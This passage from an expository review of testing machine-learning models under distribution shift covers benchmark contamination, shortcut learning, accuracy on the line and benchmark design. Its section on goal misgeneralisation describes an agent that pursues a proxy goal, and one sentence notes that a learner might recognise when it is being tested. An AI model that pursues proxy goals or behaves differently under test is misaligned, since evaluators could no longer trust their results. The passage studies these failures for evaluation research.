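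The measurements in the 2023 and 2024 studies are compatible because the studies deleted different images from the training data, although the 2024 study presents its result as a direct challenge to the earlier one. CLIP did well without close matches to the test sketches in its training data, as long as the data included other sketches. A network trained on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs can probably recognise a sketch of a dog, which is a limited kind of generalisation. A network trained only on photographs is much worse at it. CLIP's high score on ImageNet-Sketch is therefore evidence of how well it handles new combinations of familiar styles and objects, but very weak evidence of how well it would handle a style that is missing from the web.

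Some transfer between styles remained, since networks that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Li, Klein and colleagues also found that networks were quite robust to distortions they had probably never seen. Their suite applies six deliberately bizarre distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph out of small unrelated pictures. The best networks did about as well as the best of 19 human observers on three of these, and much better on the other three.

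### Left-out elements

The same problem arises when a scientist builds a test by leaving out a category that sounds important. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 such tests across three databases of materials. In each test they withheld every material with a certain element, an element from a certain part of the periodic table, or a certain crystal symmetry, and trained models on the rest. In most of their analysis, the models predicted formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements.

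Most of the tests were easy. On one database, a graph neural network scored an R² above 0.95 (1 is perfect prediction) for 85% of the left-out elements, and simple boosted decision trees did so for 68%.

Li and colleagues explain this by separating two meanings of "out of distribution". A test set is *statistically* out of distribution if some attribute, such as which elements occur, is distributed differently than in training. It is *representationally* out of distribution if the test materials lie outside the region that the training materials occupy in the model's feature space. To check the second, they reduced the features to two dimensions and estimated the density of training materials around each test material. They counted a test material as outside the region if that density was below a fixed threshold.

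- Another group had presented success on structures with five or more elements, after training on structures with fewer, as an emergent ability of large models. On the map, 92% of these structures lay inside the training region.
- When the test set was every structure with an element from the fifth period of the periodic table, 93% lay inside.
- When the left-out element was oxygen, 87% lay outside. The R² was close to 0 for those and above 0.9 for the rest.

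The difference also determined whether more training data helped. On tests mostly inside the region, errors fell as the training set grew. On hydrogen compounds in the largest database, the error rose fivefold when the training set, which contained no hydrogen, grew from 10,000 to a million structures. A developer relying on the easy tests would have predicted that the extra data would reduce this error.

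Whether a material is inside the region depends on how the learner represents it. Most of the models received elements as lists of properties such as electronegativity, so an unfamiliar element could fall between familiar ones. A language model given text descriptions, in which an element's symbol is just another token, did worst on most of the left-out elements despite good in-distribution accuracy. A shift that sounds mild can also be severe. Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on the 2018 version of one of these databases could do far worse on new compounds in a later version.

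The map is a rough guide. It discards most of the feature space, and although the average error tended to fall as density rose, some materials in dense regions still had large errors.

### Reworded test questions in language-model training

For language models, the usual worry is that the training text contains the test questions themselves. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that pose the same underlying problem in different words, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the test question. These are harder to catch. They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3, covering all of the later training stages and a 1% sample of the pretraining text. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python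 exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming contests. Standard filters look mainly for matching text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

They then measured the effect on questions that had no duplicates in the training data. They split MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form, into halves of 125 and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of one half. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, the same as on the half whose rewritten versions the model had seen. Fine-tuning on the texts closest to MuSR in Olmo's later training data, which were not duplicates, barely changed accuracy. On TrueDetective, a different set of mysteries, the score stayed at 28 to 30%.

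The same-shift claim would therefore hold for new MuSR puzzles written in the same way, and testing the learner on them would not show how narrow its skill was.

Other results fit this pattern less well. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised accuracy on its unseen half by 7 points, but it also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another coding benchmark, from 55% to 67%. Training on rewritten versions of ZebraLogic's logic puzzles hardly helped, and in one case did harm. The flat TrueDetective score is also weak evidence, because Olmo 3 was already close to guessing on that benchmark.

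Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a level of contamination they consider realistic, with four rewritten versions of each puzzle in the seen half of MuSR among 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without the rewritten puzzles. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model trained without them got worse, falling from 57% to 51% over the last five passes.

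If developers try to bring every common task into the training data, which Spiesberger and colleagues accept as a legitimate aim, passing a test shows what those data cover. Users still need to know whether their own task is covered.

### Measuring coverage when the training data are undisclosed

An evaluator who can't see the training data can use a public collection as a stand-in. Li, Klein and colleagues used LAION this way, comparing it with test sets by the Fréchet inception distance, which measures differences in the average and spread of image features. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own distorted images. If a kind of image is common in LAION, a private web collection probably contains it too, but its absence from LAION is much weaker evidence that the private collection lacks it. The distance can also mislead because it compares whole distributions,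 as the impulse-noise experiment showed. A few thousand distorted pictures among hundreds of millions would hardly change the distance, but they might be enough for a network to learn the distortion.

Low scores also do not reliably show that a test shift is far from the training data. Li, Klein and colleagues count it as a sign of novelty that networks do worse on their distortions than on ImageNet-C, but they chose those distortions partly because they were difficult. And a network that generalised well would score highly even on a new shift.

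An evaluator who can fine-tune the learner has a better test, which is to measure how much accuracy rises after training on the distortion. Li, Klein and colleagues fine-tuned one large network on training images altered with their distortions, to check that the task was solvable. Accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on the mosaics and from 25% to 67% on images covered in stickers. Such large rises suggest that earlier training had not covered these distortions well. On a distortion that changes brightness in a checkerboard pattern, accuracy rose only from 88% to 98%, so an evaluator can't tell whether the network had generalised or had already seen something similar.

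An evaluator could adapt Mintun and colleagues' pair of corruption sets into a method that needs only the learner's answers. The evaluator trains a reference network on known data and builds two suites that are equally hard for that network, one of familiar shifts and one of unfamiliar ones. If a learner with undisclosed training data does much better on the familiar suite, its training probably covered those shifts. A small gap is weak evidence, since networks without special augmentation differed by up to 3.4 points between Mintun and colleagues' two sets, but the gap for Patch Gaussian was 7.3 points. For language models, Spiesberger and colleagues similarly recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, chosen so that the model scores well above chance on it. A gain on only the first benchmark then suggests a narrow skill.

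The developer could also measure the distances without releasing any data. The evaluator would hand over the test items after the final scoring, and the developer would report each item's similarity to its nearest training example. The evaluator could then report accuracy separately for near and far items, as the first CLIP study did for sketches. But she would have to trust the developer's figures, and the similarity measure might miss duplicates. In Olmo's data, semantic duplicates became rarer as similarity fell, but Spiesberger and colleagues searched only the most similar 0.1% of training items for each problem, so they could not count duplicates outside that group.

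## Which tests could have exposed a shortcut

A shortcut may still work on data unlike anything in training, so passing a shift test that uses such data can provide little evidence of generalisation. As with the Python and Java tests, a pass is evidence of generalisation only to the extent that a learner that had not generalised would probably have failed.

### Two rules that pass the same ten tests

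Suppose a learner has to tell cows from camels. In 95% of the training photographs the background matches the animal, with cows on pasture and camels on sand. Two rules would do well on such photographs.

- Rule A goes by the animal's shape. It is right 85% of the time, against any background.
- Rule B goes by the background. It is right as often as background and label agree, which in training is 95% of the time.

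An evaluator sets the pass mark at 80% accuracy and collects photographs from ten new countries, where background and label agree 82% to 92% of the time. Both rules pass all ten tests. If the test sets are large, both rules were almost certain to pass, so the results don't change the odds between them. An eleventh country with 75% agreement would expose rule B, which would score 75% and fail.

Without that eleventh test, rule B looks like the better learner. Its in-distribution accuracy is ten points higher, and it beats rule A in every country where agreement is above 85%. If agreement stays between 82% and 92% throughout the population of shifts, rule B even satisfies the same-family claim, and the bound on its failure share calculated from the number of random passes is correct. But it can fail outside that population, for instance on a dairy farm in a desert.

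Real learners often use both the background and the shape. Suppose a learner follows the background in a share *w* of photographs, chosen at random, and the shape in the rest. On a test where agreement is *r*, its accuracy is 0.85 − *w*(0.85 − *r*). It can pass while following the background in up to 50% of photographs when agreement is 75%, up to 14% when agreement is 50%, and up to 7% when agreement is 10%. A test that reverses the correlation therefore detects much weaker reliance on the shortcut than one that only weakens the correlation.

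### Likelihood ratios and severe tests

An evaluator usually doesn't know how often the background agrees with the label, or even whether the background is the relevant shortcut. She can still estimate how often each kind of learner would pass a test. Suppose that on each of ten tests a general learner passes with probability 0.95 and a shortcut learner with probability 0.90. If the results are independent for each kind of learner, ten passes multiply the odds that the learner is general by (0.95/0.90)^10, or about 1.7. Passing a single test on which those probabilities are 0.95 for a general learner and 0.05 for a shortcut learner multiplies the odds by 19. If the odds were even beforehand, the ten passes raise the probability that the learner is general to 63%, and the single pass raises it to 95%. It would take 55 of the weaker tests to match the stronger one. If all ten tests use backgrounds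 so similar that the first result determines the other nine, ten passes multiply the odds by only 1.06.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has built an account of evidence on a similar idea, which she calls severe testing. A result supports a claim, on her account, only if the claim has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. One simple measure of this is the probability that a shortcut learner would have failed at least once, which is 65% for the ten weak tests and 95% for the strong one. The weak tests do better on this measure than in the odds because it ignores the 40% chance that a general learner would also have failed at least one of them. Mayo does not assign probabilities to hypotheses, so severity neither requires a starting estimate of how common shortcut learners are nor provides a probability that this particular learner is general.

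### Does varied evidence confirm more?

Philosophers of science have long debated whether varied evidence supports a hypothesis more than the same amount of similar evidence. Paul Horwich argued in the 1980s that it does when it eliminates more of the plausible rivals. Suppose an evaluator gives a 50% probability to a general learner, 40% to one that relies on backgrounds and 10% to one that relies on the texture of the animal's coat. She runs a test with reversed backgrounds, which the background learner passes 5% of the time and the other two pass 95% of the time. After a pass, the general learner's probability is about 80%. A second pass on new photographs with reversed backgrounds raises it only to 83%, and further passes can't raise it much more because the texture learner usually passes these tests too. If her second test is instead one that the texture learner passes only 5% of the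 time and the other two pass 95% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 95%.

The shifts have to rule out different rival explanations of the learner's success, and shifts that look dissimilar may not do this. Photographs taken at night, in snow and with a cheap camera look very different, but the cows in all of them may be standing in fields, so the photographs may not reveal whether the learner relies on the fields. Ye and colleagues tested algorithms on two groups of benchmarks, one dominated by new features and the other by altered correlations, and likewise found that algorithms that were strong on one kind of shift had limitations on the other.

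Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in the early 2000s that repeating a test can give stronger evidence than varying it. In a simplified version of their model, the evaluator thinks there is only a 10% chance that her scoring program works. If it is broken, it reports a pass at random 20% of the time. Two passes from the same program multiply the odds that the learner really met the threshold by 3.8, while one pass from each of two such programs multiplies them by 2.4. The repeated pass is stronger evidence because it suggests that the program works. This advantage disappears if a broken program would report a pass more than about 44% of the time. The usual worry about shift tests is that they are too easy to pass, and in that case varied tests give stronger evidence.

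### Accuracy on the line

If a shift test separates general learners from shortcut learners, learners with the same in-distribution accuracy should sometimes get quite different scores on it. On many popular tests, their scores are similar. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its in-distribution accuracy. They rescaled both accuracies with the probit transform, which stretches the ends of the scale, so that a rise from 98% to 99% is a bigger step than a rise from 50% to 51%. On many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a rising straight line, a pattern now called accuracy on the line.

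| Training data | Shifted test | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | A rebuilt test set (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (WILDS) | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras (WILDS), pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras (WILDS), models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |

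Training on more data, training for longer or changing the settings moved a model along the line but rarely off it. The line usually lay below the diagonal, so the models lost accuracy under the shift. But where the fit is as close as 0.99, a model's in-distribution accuracy closely predicts its shifted score, and two models that tie on the in-distribution test will almost always pass or fail the shift test together. The shift test then measures how much accuracy such models lose, but gives very little evidence about which of them relies on a shortcut.

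The tumour data were an exception. Among models with about 95% in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95%. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread without eliminating it. The points were also scattered for some artificial corruptions, such as Gaussian noise.

### When a shift reveals a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute accuracy on the line to flaws in the tests, whereas some researchers have taken it as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation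 Learning* describes one such condition, which is that the correlation between the label and features that don't cause it must either reverse in the test or become much weaker relative to the noise.

The cows and camels example shows why the line disappears. Suppose several learners differ only in *w*, the share of photographs where they follow the background. Their in-distribution accuracy is 85% plus 10*w* points. In a country with 90% agreement they score 85% plus 5*w* points, so the two accuracies rise together. In a country with 75% agreement they score 85% minus 10*w* points, so the learner that did best in training does worst. The relationship changes direction at 85% agreement, below which the background is a poorer guide than the shape. The correlation between background and label does not have to reverse for this to happen. However, a learner that always follows the background fails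 only once agreement drops below 80%.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then audited leading datasets, including ones from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. They call such datasets misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. The WILDS satellite images are probably an example. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that the test images come from later years but do not reverse a correlation present in training. Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.984 on that shift.

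Few datasets met the conditions, and Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for more where an event such as a pandemic has changed the usual correlations. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that their analysis also found spurious correlations to be a concern in CivilComments, the WILDS dataset of online comments. It describes a medical model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert after diagnosing one. Testing this model at new hospitals would not expose the shortcut if their X-rays also came mostly from treated patients, but testing it on patients who have a collapsed lung and no tube yet would.

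Colored MNIST meets the condition by design. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version in which standard methods did well in two domains (labelled +90% and +80%) and badly in a third (−90%), where the link between colour and label is reversed. Adding a +70% domain left a wide gap between the worst and the median accuracy, but adding a −80% domain nearly closed it because the methods could then train on one reversed domain and be tested on the other.

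But accuracy on the line does not always mean that a test is too weak. Suppose three learners all follow the background in 30% of photographs and go by shape in the rest, where their accuracies are 65%, 75% and 85%. In training they score 74%, 81% and 88%. On a test where the background agrees with the label in only 10% of photographs, they score 48.5%, 55.5% and 62.5%. These scores fall on a straight line when plotted against the training scores, even though the test reverses the shortcut and all three learners fail. The pattern depends on the models plotted as well as the shift, and a line shows that a test leaves the shortcut intact only if the models differ in how much they use it.

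### Inverse relations and how to miss them

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed how much the choice of models matters. They started with ten networks that the creators of the tumour dataset had trained from different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. They also trained 24,000 models with an added penalty that pushes copies of the last layer to rely on different features.

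Within most of the ten groups, models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. The ordinary models had a narrow range of in-distribution accuracies, and the trend became obvious only with the deliberately varied ones. Among the varied models, there was also a range where both accuracies rose together until accuracy at the new hospital peaked. When Teney, Oh and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models that had trained for ten passes, with all ten groups on one chart, the inverse trend disappeared and the points formed a vertical line. An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues had found the same vertical line and reported no trade-off on any dataset.

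A simple model reproduces the rise and fall. With one reliable feature *x* and one spurious feature *z*, the equations that Teney, Oh and colleagues use become

*y* = *x* + noise of variance 1

*z* = *y* + noise of variance *v*

Let *v* be 0.25 in training and 4 in the test, so the shift makes the spurious feature much noisier without reversing it. A learner that predicts (1 − *w*)*x* + *wz* has a mean squared error of (1 − *w*)² + *w*²*v*.

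| Weight *w* on the spurious feature | Error in training conditions | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

Putting a weight of up to 0.2 on the spurious feature improves both the training and shifted scores. From 0.2 to 0.8, more weight improves the training score but worsens the shifted score, and 0.8 gives the best training score and the largest shifted error in the table. Anyone who compared only learners with weights between 0 and 0.2 would see the two scores improve together, the pattern known as "accuracy on the line".

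Teney, Oh and colleagues found that in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift were inversely related, to varying extents, on four of five further datasets. One was Waterbirds, which pairs pictures of birds with land or water backgrounds. There, choosing when to stop training by in-distribution accuracy lowered accuracy under shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* reports that noisy data and nuisance features can be enough to make the correlation between the two accuracies negative.

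A test's overall score can rise with in-distribution accuracy even when the relation is inverse on some of its examples. In a test of 1,000 cow and camel photographs where the background matches the animal in 88%, rule B scores 88% and beats rule A. On the other 120 photographs, rule A gets about 102 right and rule B gets none. An evaluator can turn this weak test into a strong one, without new data, by scoring those 120 separately.

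She could do that only because she knew what to look for. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues search for such examples automatically in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025). They train hundreds or thousands of models, record which test examples each gets right, and use an optimiser to find a subset of a given size on which shifted accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with in-distribution accuracy. They then check the correlation on models not used in the search.

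| Dataset | Shifted test examples | Largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tumour patches, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS (objects) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Tumour patches, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
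| PACS (objects in several art styles) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The correlation was +0.86 on the full chest X-ray test and −0.60 on the selected 77%. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the method isn't just selecting difficult or mislabelled cases. In Terra Incognita, it selected animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared and left out those standing in the middle of the frame in daylight.

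Because the optimiser selects for a negative correlation, finding one is weaker evidence than it would be in a group named in advance. Checking on unseen models shows the pattern isn't peculiar to the models used in the search, but doesn't identify the shortcut. The PACS result is some reassurance that the method can't produce a large subset from just any dataset.

### Equal scores, different learners

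In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain how equally accurate learners can differ so much. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. Some may use the features the developer intended, and others may rely on shortcuts. Their held-out accuracy doesn't distinguish them, so something arbitrary, such as the random seed, determines which one the developer gets.

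Some shortcuts make the learner more accurate in training. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors draw around lesions they think are cancerous. The ink carries information that the picture of the skin may lack, so a learner that ignores it will probably score worse in training, and every good run of the pipeline should have the same defect. When a pipeline is underspecified, however, a predictor without the defect can score just as well, and training may or may not produce it.

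To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained several models with the same pipeline, varying only arbitrary choices, and gave them stress tests. Each test checks an explicit requirement for how a model should behave. A test may compare subgroups, use shifted data, or change something about an input that shouldn't affect the output and check whether it does. The models behaved differently on these tests in every application they studied, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

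A pass therefore applies only to the trained learner that was tested. If the developer retrains it with the same code and data but a new seed, the new version may fail, as could happen with the tumour classifiers at the fifth hospital.

The evaluator can also use such copies to judge a test before relying on it. If twenty equally accurate copies get widely different scores on a shift test, the test measures something that the ordinary test misses. If they all get the same score, either the test can't distinguish them or they all rely on the same features, which could still be shortcuts.

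### The agent that ran past the coin

The examples so far concern classifiers, which lose accuracy when a shortcut stops working. An agent, a learner that takes actions to earn rewards, can instead remain skilful but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralisation and demonstrate it in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end.

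A program generates the levels, so the agent can train on a great variety of them and then be tested on levels it has never seen. A trained agent passes this test easily. But going right and going to the coin earn the same reward on every such level, so passing any number of them would not change the odds that the agent has learned to do one rather than the other.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. They also tested whether the agent had learned to head for the wall at the end or to move right, and their experiments favoured moving right.

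Even this test needs a sensible pass mark, because an agent that runs through the whole level will sometimes hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a baseline agent collected the moved coin 55.5% of the time and the standard trained agent did so only 3.6 percentage points more often. The trained agent would have passed with a mark of 50%, although its small advantage over the baseline may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. To get a base rate, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

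Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent pursue it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to go for them anywhere. Variety helped less in a similar maze experiment. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere, and it still relied on location until the training region for the cheese was quite large. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape, which training had not settled.

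### The rivals that remain

A sceptic can object that no finite set of tests is enough, because infinitely many rules agree with the intended one on every tested input and differ from it elsewhere. For example, moving the coin excludes the rule "go right", but not "go to the coin unless the sky is green".

The usual reply is that an evaluator needs to exclude only the plausible rules, which is a finite task if she can list them. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that a sample identifies the true rule among a finite list of candidates if, for every pair of candidates, it includes at least one input on which they disagree. Suppose there are ten candidates, which make 45 pairs, and every pair disagrees on at least 1% of inputs. The probability that *n* random inputs fail to distinguish at least one pair is then at most 45 × 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5% at 677 inputs. If the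 learner follows its rule without error, an evaluator who chooses each input so that two remaining candidates disagree on it needs at most nine inputs, because each answer eliminates at least one candidate.

The proof also requires that every input has some chance of being sampled. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, inputs on which "go right" and "go to the coin" disagree never appear, so testing on 677 levels, or even a million, can't show which rule the learner follows.

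Listing the shortcuts to test for is the harder part. Langosco and colleagues expect learners to pick up proxies that correlate with the intended goal in training and are easier to learn, perhaps because they use simpler features or bring more frequent reward. "Go right" is therefore a much more plausible shortcut than a rule about green skies. An evaluator can search the training data for such correlations, such as cows with pastures, collapsed lungs with chest tubes, or the coin with the right-hand end of the level. She can also check where retrained copies of the learner disagree. But a learner can combine several shortcuts or use one that nobody thought of, and moving the coin would not rule out a learner that recognises when it is being tested.

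The reply still seems right to us for most decisions, since engineers and doctors also act after ruling out the explanations they have reason to take seriously. But it supports the beyond-family claim only for conditions where the shortcuts ruled out were the main danger. If the evaluator still gives a 10% probability to shortcuts that she hasn't listed and that her tests don't affect, passing every test cannot bring that probability below 10%.

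## How series of shift tests are designed

An evaluator who can't list every shortcut the learner might use still has to decide which conditions to test, in what order, and how severe to make each shift. She also has to decide how much of each result to tell the developer, when to stop using a test, and whether to base the next test on the learner's last failure.

If the learner stays the same, the order of the tests doesn't affect the final evidence. Likelihood ratios of 19, 3 and 1.1 multiply to about 63 in any order. Order matters when the learner changes between tests, either because the developer repairs it or because it adapts by itself.

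Severity matters in every design, because a shift test can't separate general learners from shortcut learners if it is so mild that they all pass or so harsh that they all fail.

### Tests held in reserve

The simplest design is to collect several different shift tests, hold them back and use each one only once. The developer whose learner describes how programs run might hold back Java, Haskell and Fortran. She freezes the learner and scores it on Java. No earlier Java score has guided her choices, so she can accept this one without adjustment.

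If the learner fails the Java test, the researcher will want to know why, and Java becomes development data. Once she has changed the learner to cope with Java, passing that test is little evidence that it can handle unfamiliar languages, so she has to use Haskell next. She needs another unused test in reserve for each failure.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of passing by luck, even when each test is fresh. Suppose the developer of the tumour classifier has five sets of ten randomly drawn hospitals, and revises the classifier and moves to the next set each time it fails at any hospital. If the revisions achieve nothing and all five versions fail at 26% of hospitals, each version has about a 5% chance of passing its set, but the chance that at least one passes is 22%. The evaluator should therefore report how many sets the developer used, along with the final pass.

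A reserved test can also lose its value before anyone uses it, if the learner's training data already covers it. For example, Java can't serve as a reserve test for a language model trained on public code, even if the developer intended it to, because public code includes Java.

An evaluator has good reason to retire a test if developers have used its scores to make choices, or if nearly every learner now passes it. Language researchers have mostly retired tests for the second reason. *Dynatask* (2022) describes a cycle in which researchers create a new benchmark once models do very well on the current one. It presents software for building benchmarks, which also lets researchers revise a benchmark as models saturate it.

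A retired test is still useful for checking that a repair hasn't broken something else, since failing an easy test is just as alarming as before. But if the evaluator keeps only the tests that learners fail, the failure rate on those tests can't be used to estimate the failure rate in the population.

### Re-splitting one dataset

Collecting new domains is expensive, so designers often make a shift test from data they already have. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, give a general recipe for this and apply it to systems that predict where a vehicle will go next. The recipe has two functions:

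- The characterisation function *c* describes each recorded traffic scene, for example by a count or a score.
- The splitting function *f* uses that description to assign the scene either to a "seen" part, for training and validation, or to an "unseen" part, for the test.

The first function sets the axis of variation, and the second sets which end of that axis the developer's learner is not trained on. A designer can replace either function without changing the other, and can add an axis without recording new scenes. Navarro and colleagues built three tests from about 45,000 scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, holding out about 15% of the scenes for each test.

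- **BackgroundAgents** counts the road users that human annotators judged irrelevant to what the self-driving car does. It holds out the scenes with the most of them and deletes those road users from the test scenes, which ideally should not change the prediction.
- **EgoSafeShift** scores how much each scene matters for the car's safety and holds out the highest scores.
- **Environments** converts each road map into a graph, groups similar graphs and holds out the most distinct groups. These turned out to be mostly straight roads with few crossings.

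They trained four transformer-based predictors and a simple baseline that uses only the car's own past path on each split. They also trained all five on a random split as a control. The table gives the average change between validation scenes and test scenes. Final-position error is the distance from the car's true end point to the nearest of six predicted end points.

| Split | Change in final-position error | Change in collision rate |
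|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| BackgroundAgents | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| EgoSafeShift | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Environments | +13.0% | −5.4% |

The errors barely changed on the random split, so the increases elsewhere come mostly from how the scenes were divided. The choice of error measure also matters. On BackgroundAgents, the predicted paths became less accurate, but fewer of them ran into other road users, so a predictor might pass on one measure and fail on the other.

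Navarro and colleagues score each predictor in two ways. Quality compares the predictor's errors with the simple baseline's, and stability compares them with the predictor's own errors on the random split. The two rankings were almost the reverse of each other. Wayformer, a large predictor, had the best quality, while the baseline had the worst quality and the best stability. On the Environments test, the baseline's final-position error was 4.6% lower than in validation, but it was still 7.7 metres. Wayformer's rose by 8%, to 2.9 metres. A small drop in performance under shift can therefore mean only that the learner already performed poorly without it, which is a reason to define a pass by the error itself rather than by how much it changes.

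The stability score also depends on how hard the scenes are. On both parts of the Environments split, the baseline's final-position error was at least 20% lower than on the random split, so its high stability there probably comes from easier scenes.

Passing such a test shows that a learner can extrapolate along a chosen axis, which is useful if the designer suspects problems along that axis. But each split requires its own training run, so passes on all three tests come from three different networks and are evidence about the training procedure. A company that then trains its final network on all the scenes has no unseen scenes left to test it on. Navarro and colleagues also trained each predictor only once per split, so some of the differences they attribute to the shifts may be ordinary variation between runs. In BackgroundAgents, the test scenes differ from the training scenes in two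 ways, because they were the most crowded and the designers then deleted road users from them.

The three test sets have few scenes in common. BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift share 1% of their combined scenes, and the other two pairs share 9%. Navarro and colleagues take this as evidence that the tests measure distinct conditions. However, two independent random samples, each containing 15% of the scenes, would share only about 8% of their combined scenes, so test sets can overlap this little without measuring different conditions. All the scenes also come from one company's dataset, and re-splitting it can't show how a learner performs in a country or with a sensor that the dataset lacks.

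### Running submitted code on private data

A designer who wants new domains and strict secrecy can withhold the test inputs as well as the labels, and ask developers to submit their programs. *BatchBench* (Topf, Sanchez-Fernandez and Klambauer, 2026) does this for microscope images of cells. The learner must identify which of 2,000 chemical compounds the cells in an image received. Thirteen laboratories and companies, called sources in the dataset, produced the images with different microscopes and procedures. Eight sources supply training data, one supplies validation data, and four supply test data.

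A developer submits a public code repository, from which the evaluator builds a self-contained program with two functions. `adapt()` receives all the test images without labels, along with the source, batch and plate of each, and may use them to update the network. `predict()` returns an answer for each image. The evaluator therefore scores the learner together with its adaptation to the test images, which accounts for much of the best result so far.

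| Accuracy (%) | All test images | 8 control compounds | 293 reference compounds | Remaining compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.5 | 46.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Recomputing image statistics for each plate (AdaBN) | 24.4 | 64.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Training the network to use such statistics (ARM-BN) | 26.0 | 66.5 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

Guessing would score 0.05%. The eight control compounds make up 36% of the test images and contribute about 24 of ARM-BN's 26 points, so the overall score measures almost nothing about performance on the other compounds. The score also depends on the mix of compounds, which changes between training and test. The controls make up 51% of the public images, and the reference compounds rise from 25% of the public images to 55% of the test images. With a fixed threshold on overall accuracy, a learner could pass or fail because of that mix alone. Topf and colleagues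 therefore report each group separately.

Passing at all four sources would be evidence that the submitted program works with unfamiliar equipment, provided it receives a large batch of images before it answers. A laboratory with only a handful of images couldn't rely on the same accuracy. Four sources are also a very small sample, and the images of the remaining compounds come from only two of them.

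The secrecy is limited because the images come from JUMP-CP, a large public dataset, and Topf and colleagues identify the four test sources by number. Developers could have trained on those images before the leaderboard existed. The rules forbid this, including through networks that someone else pretrained, but enforcing them requires knowing every pretrained network's training data. Topf and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, and say they don't know whether its training data included JUMP-CP images. It identified 41 of 46,150 images, about as many as guessing would, so any prior exposure did not visibly help it.

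Even when the images are truly private, each published score reveals a little about the labels. The listed rules don't limit the number of submissions, although a manual evaluation step should at least slow an attacker who wants hundreds of scores.

### Writing new items against the current model

Unlike the designs described so far, adversarial data collection bases its tests on how the learner fails. People study the current model's behaviour and write new items that it gets wrong. This can reveal shortcuts that no designer thought to list.

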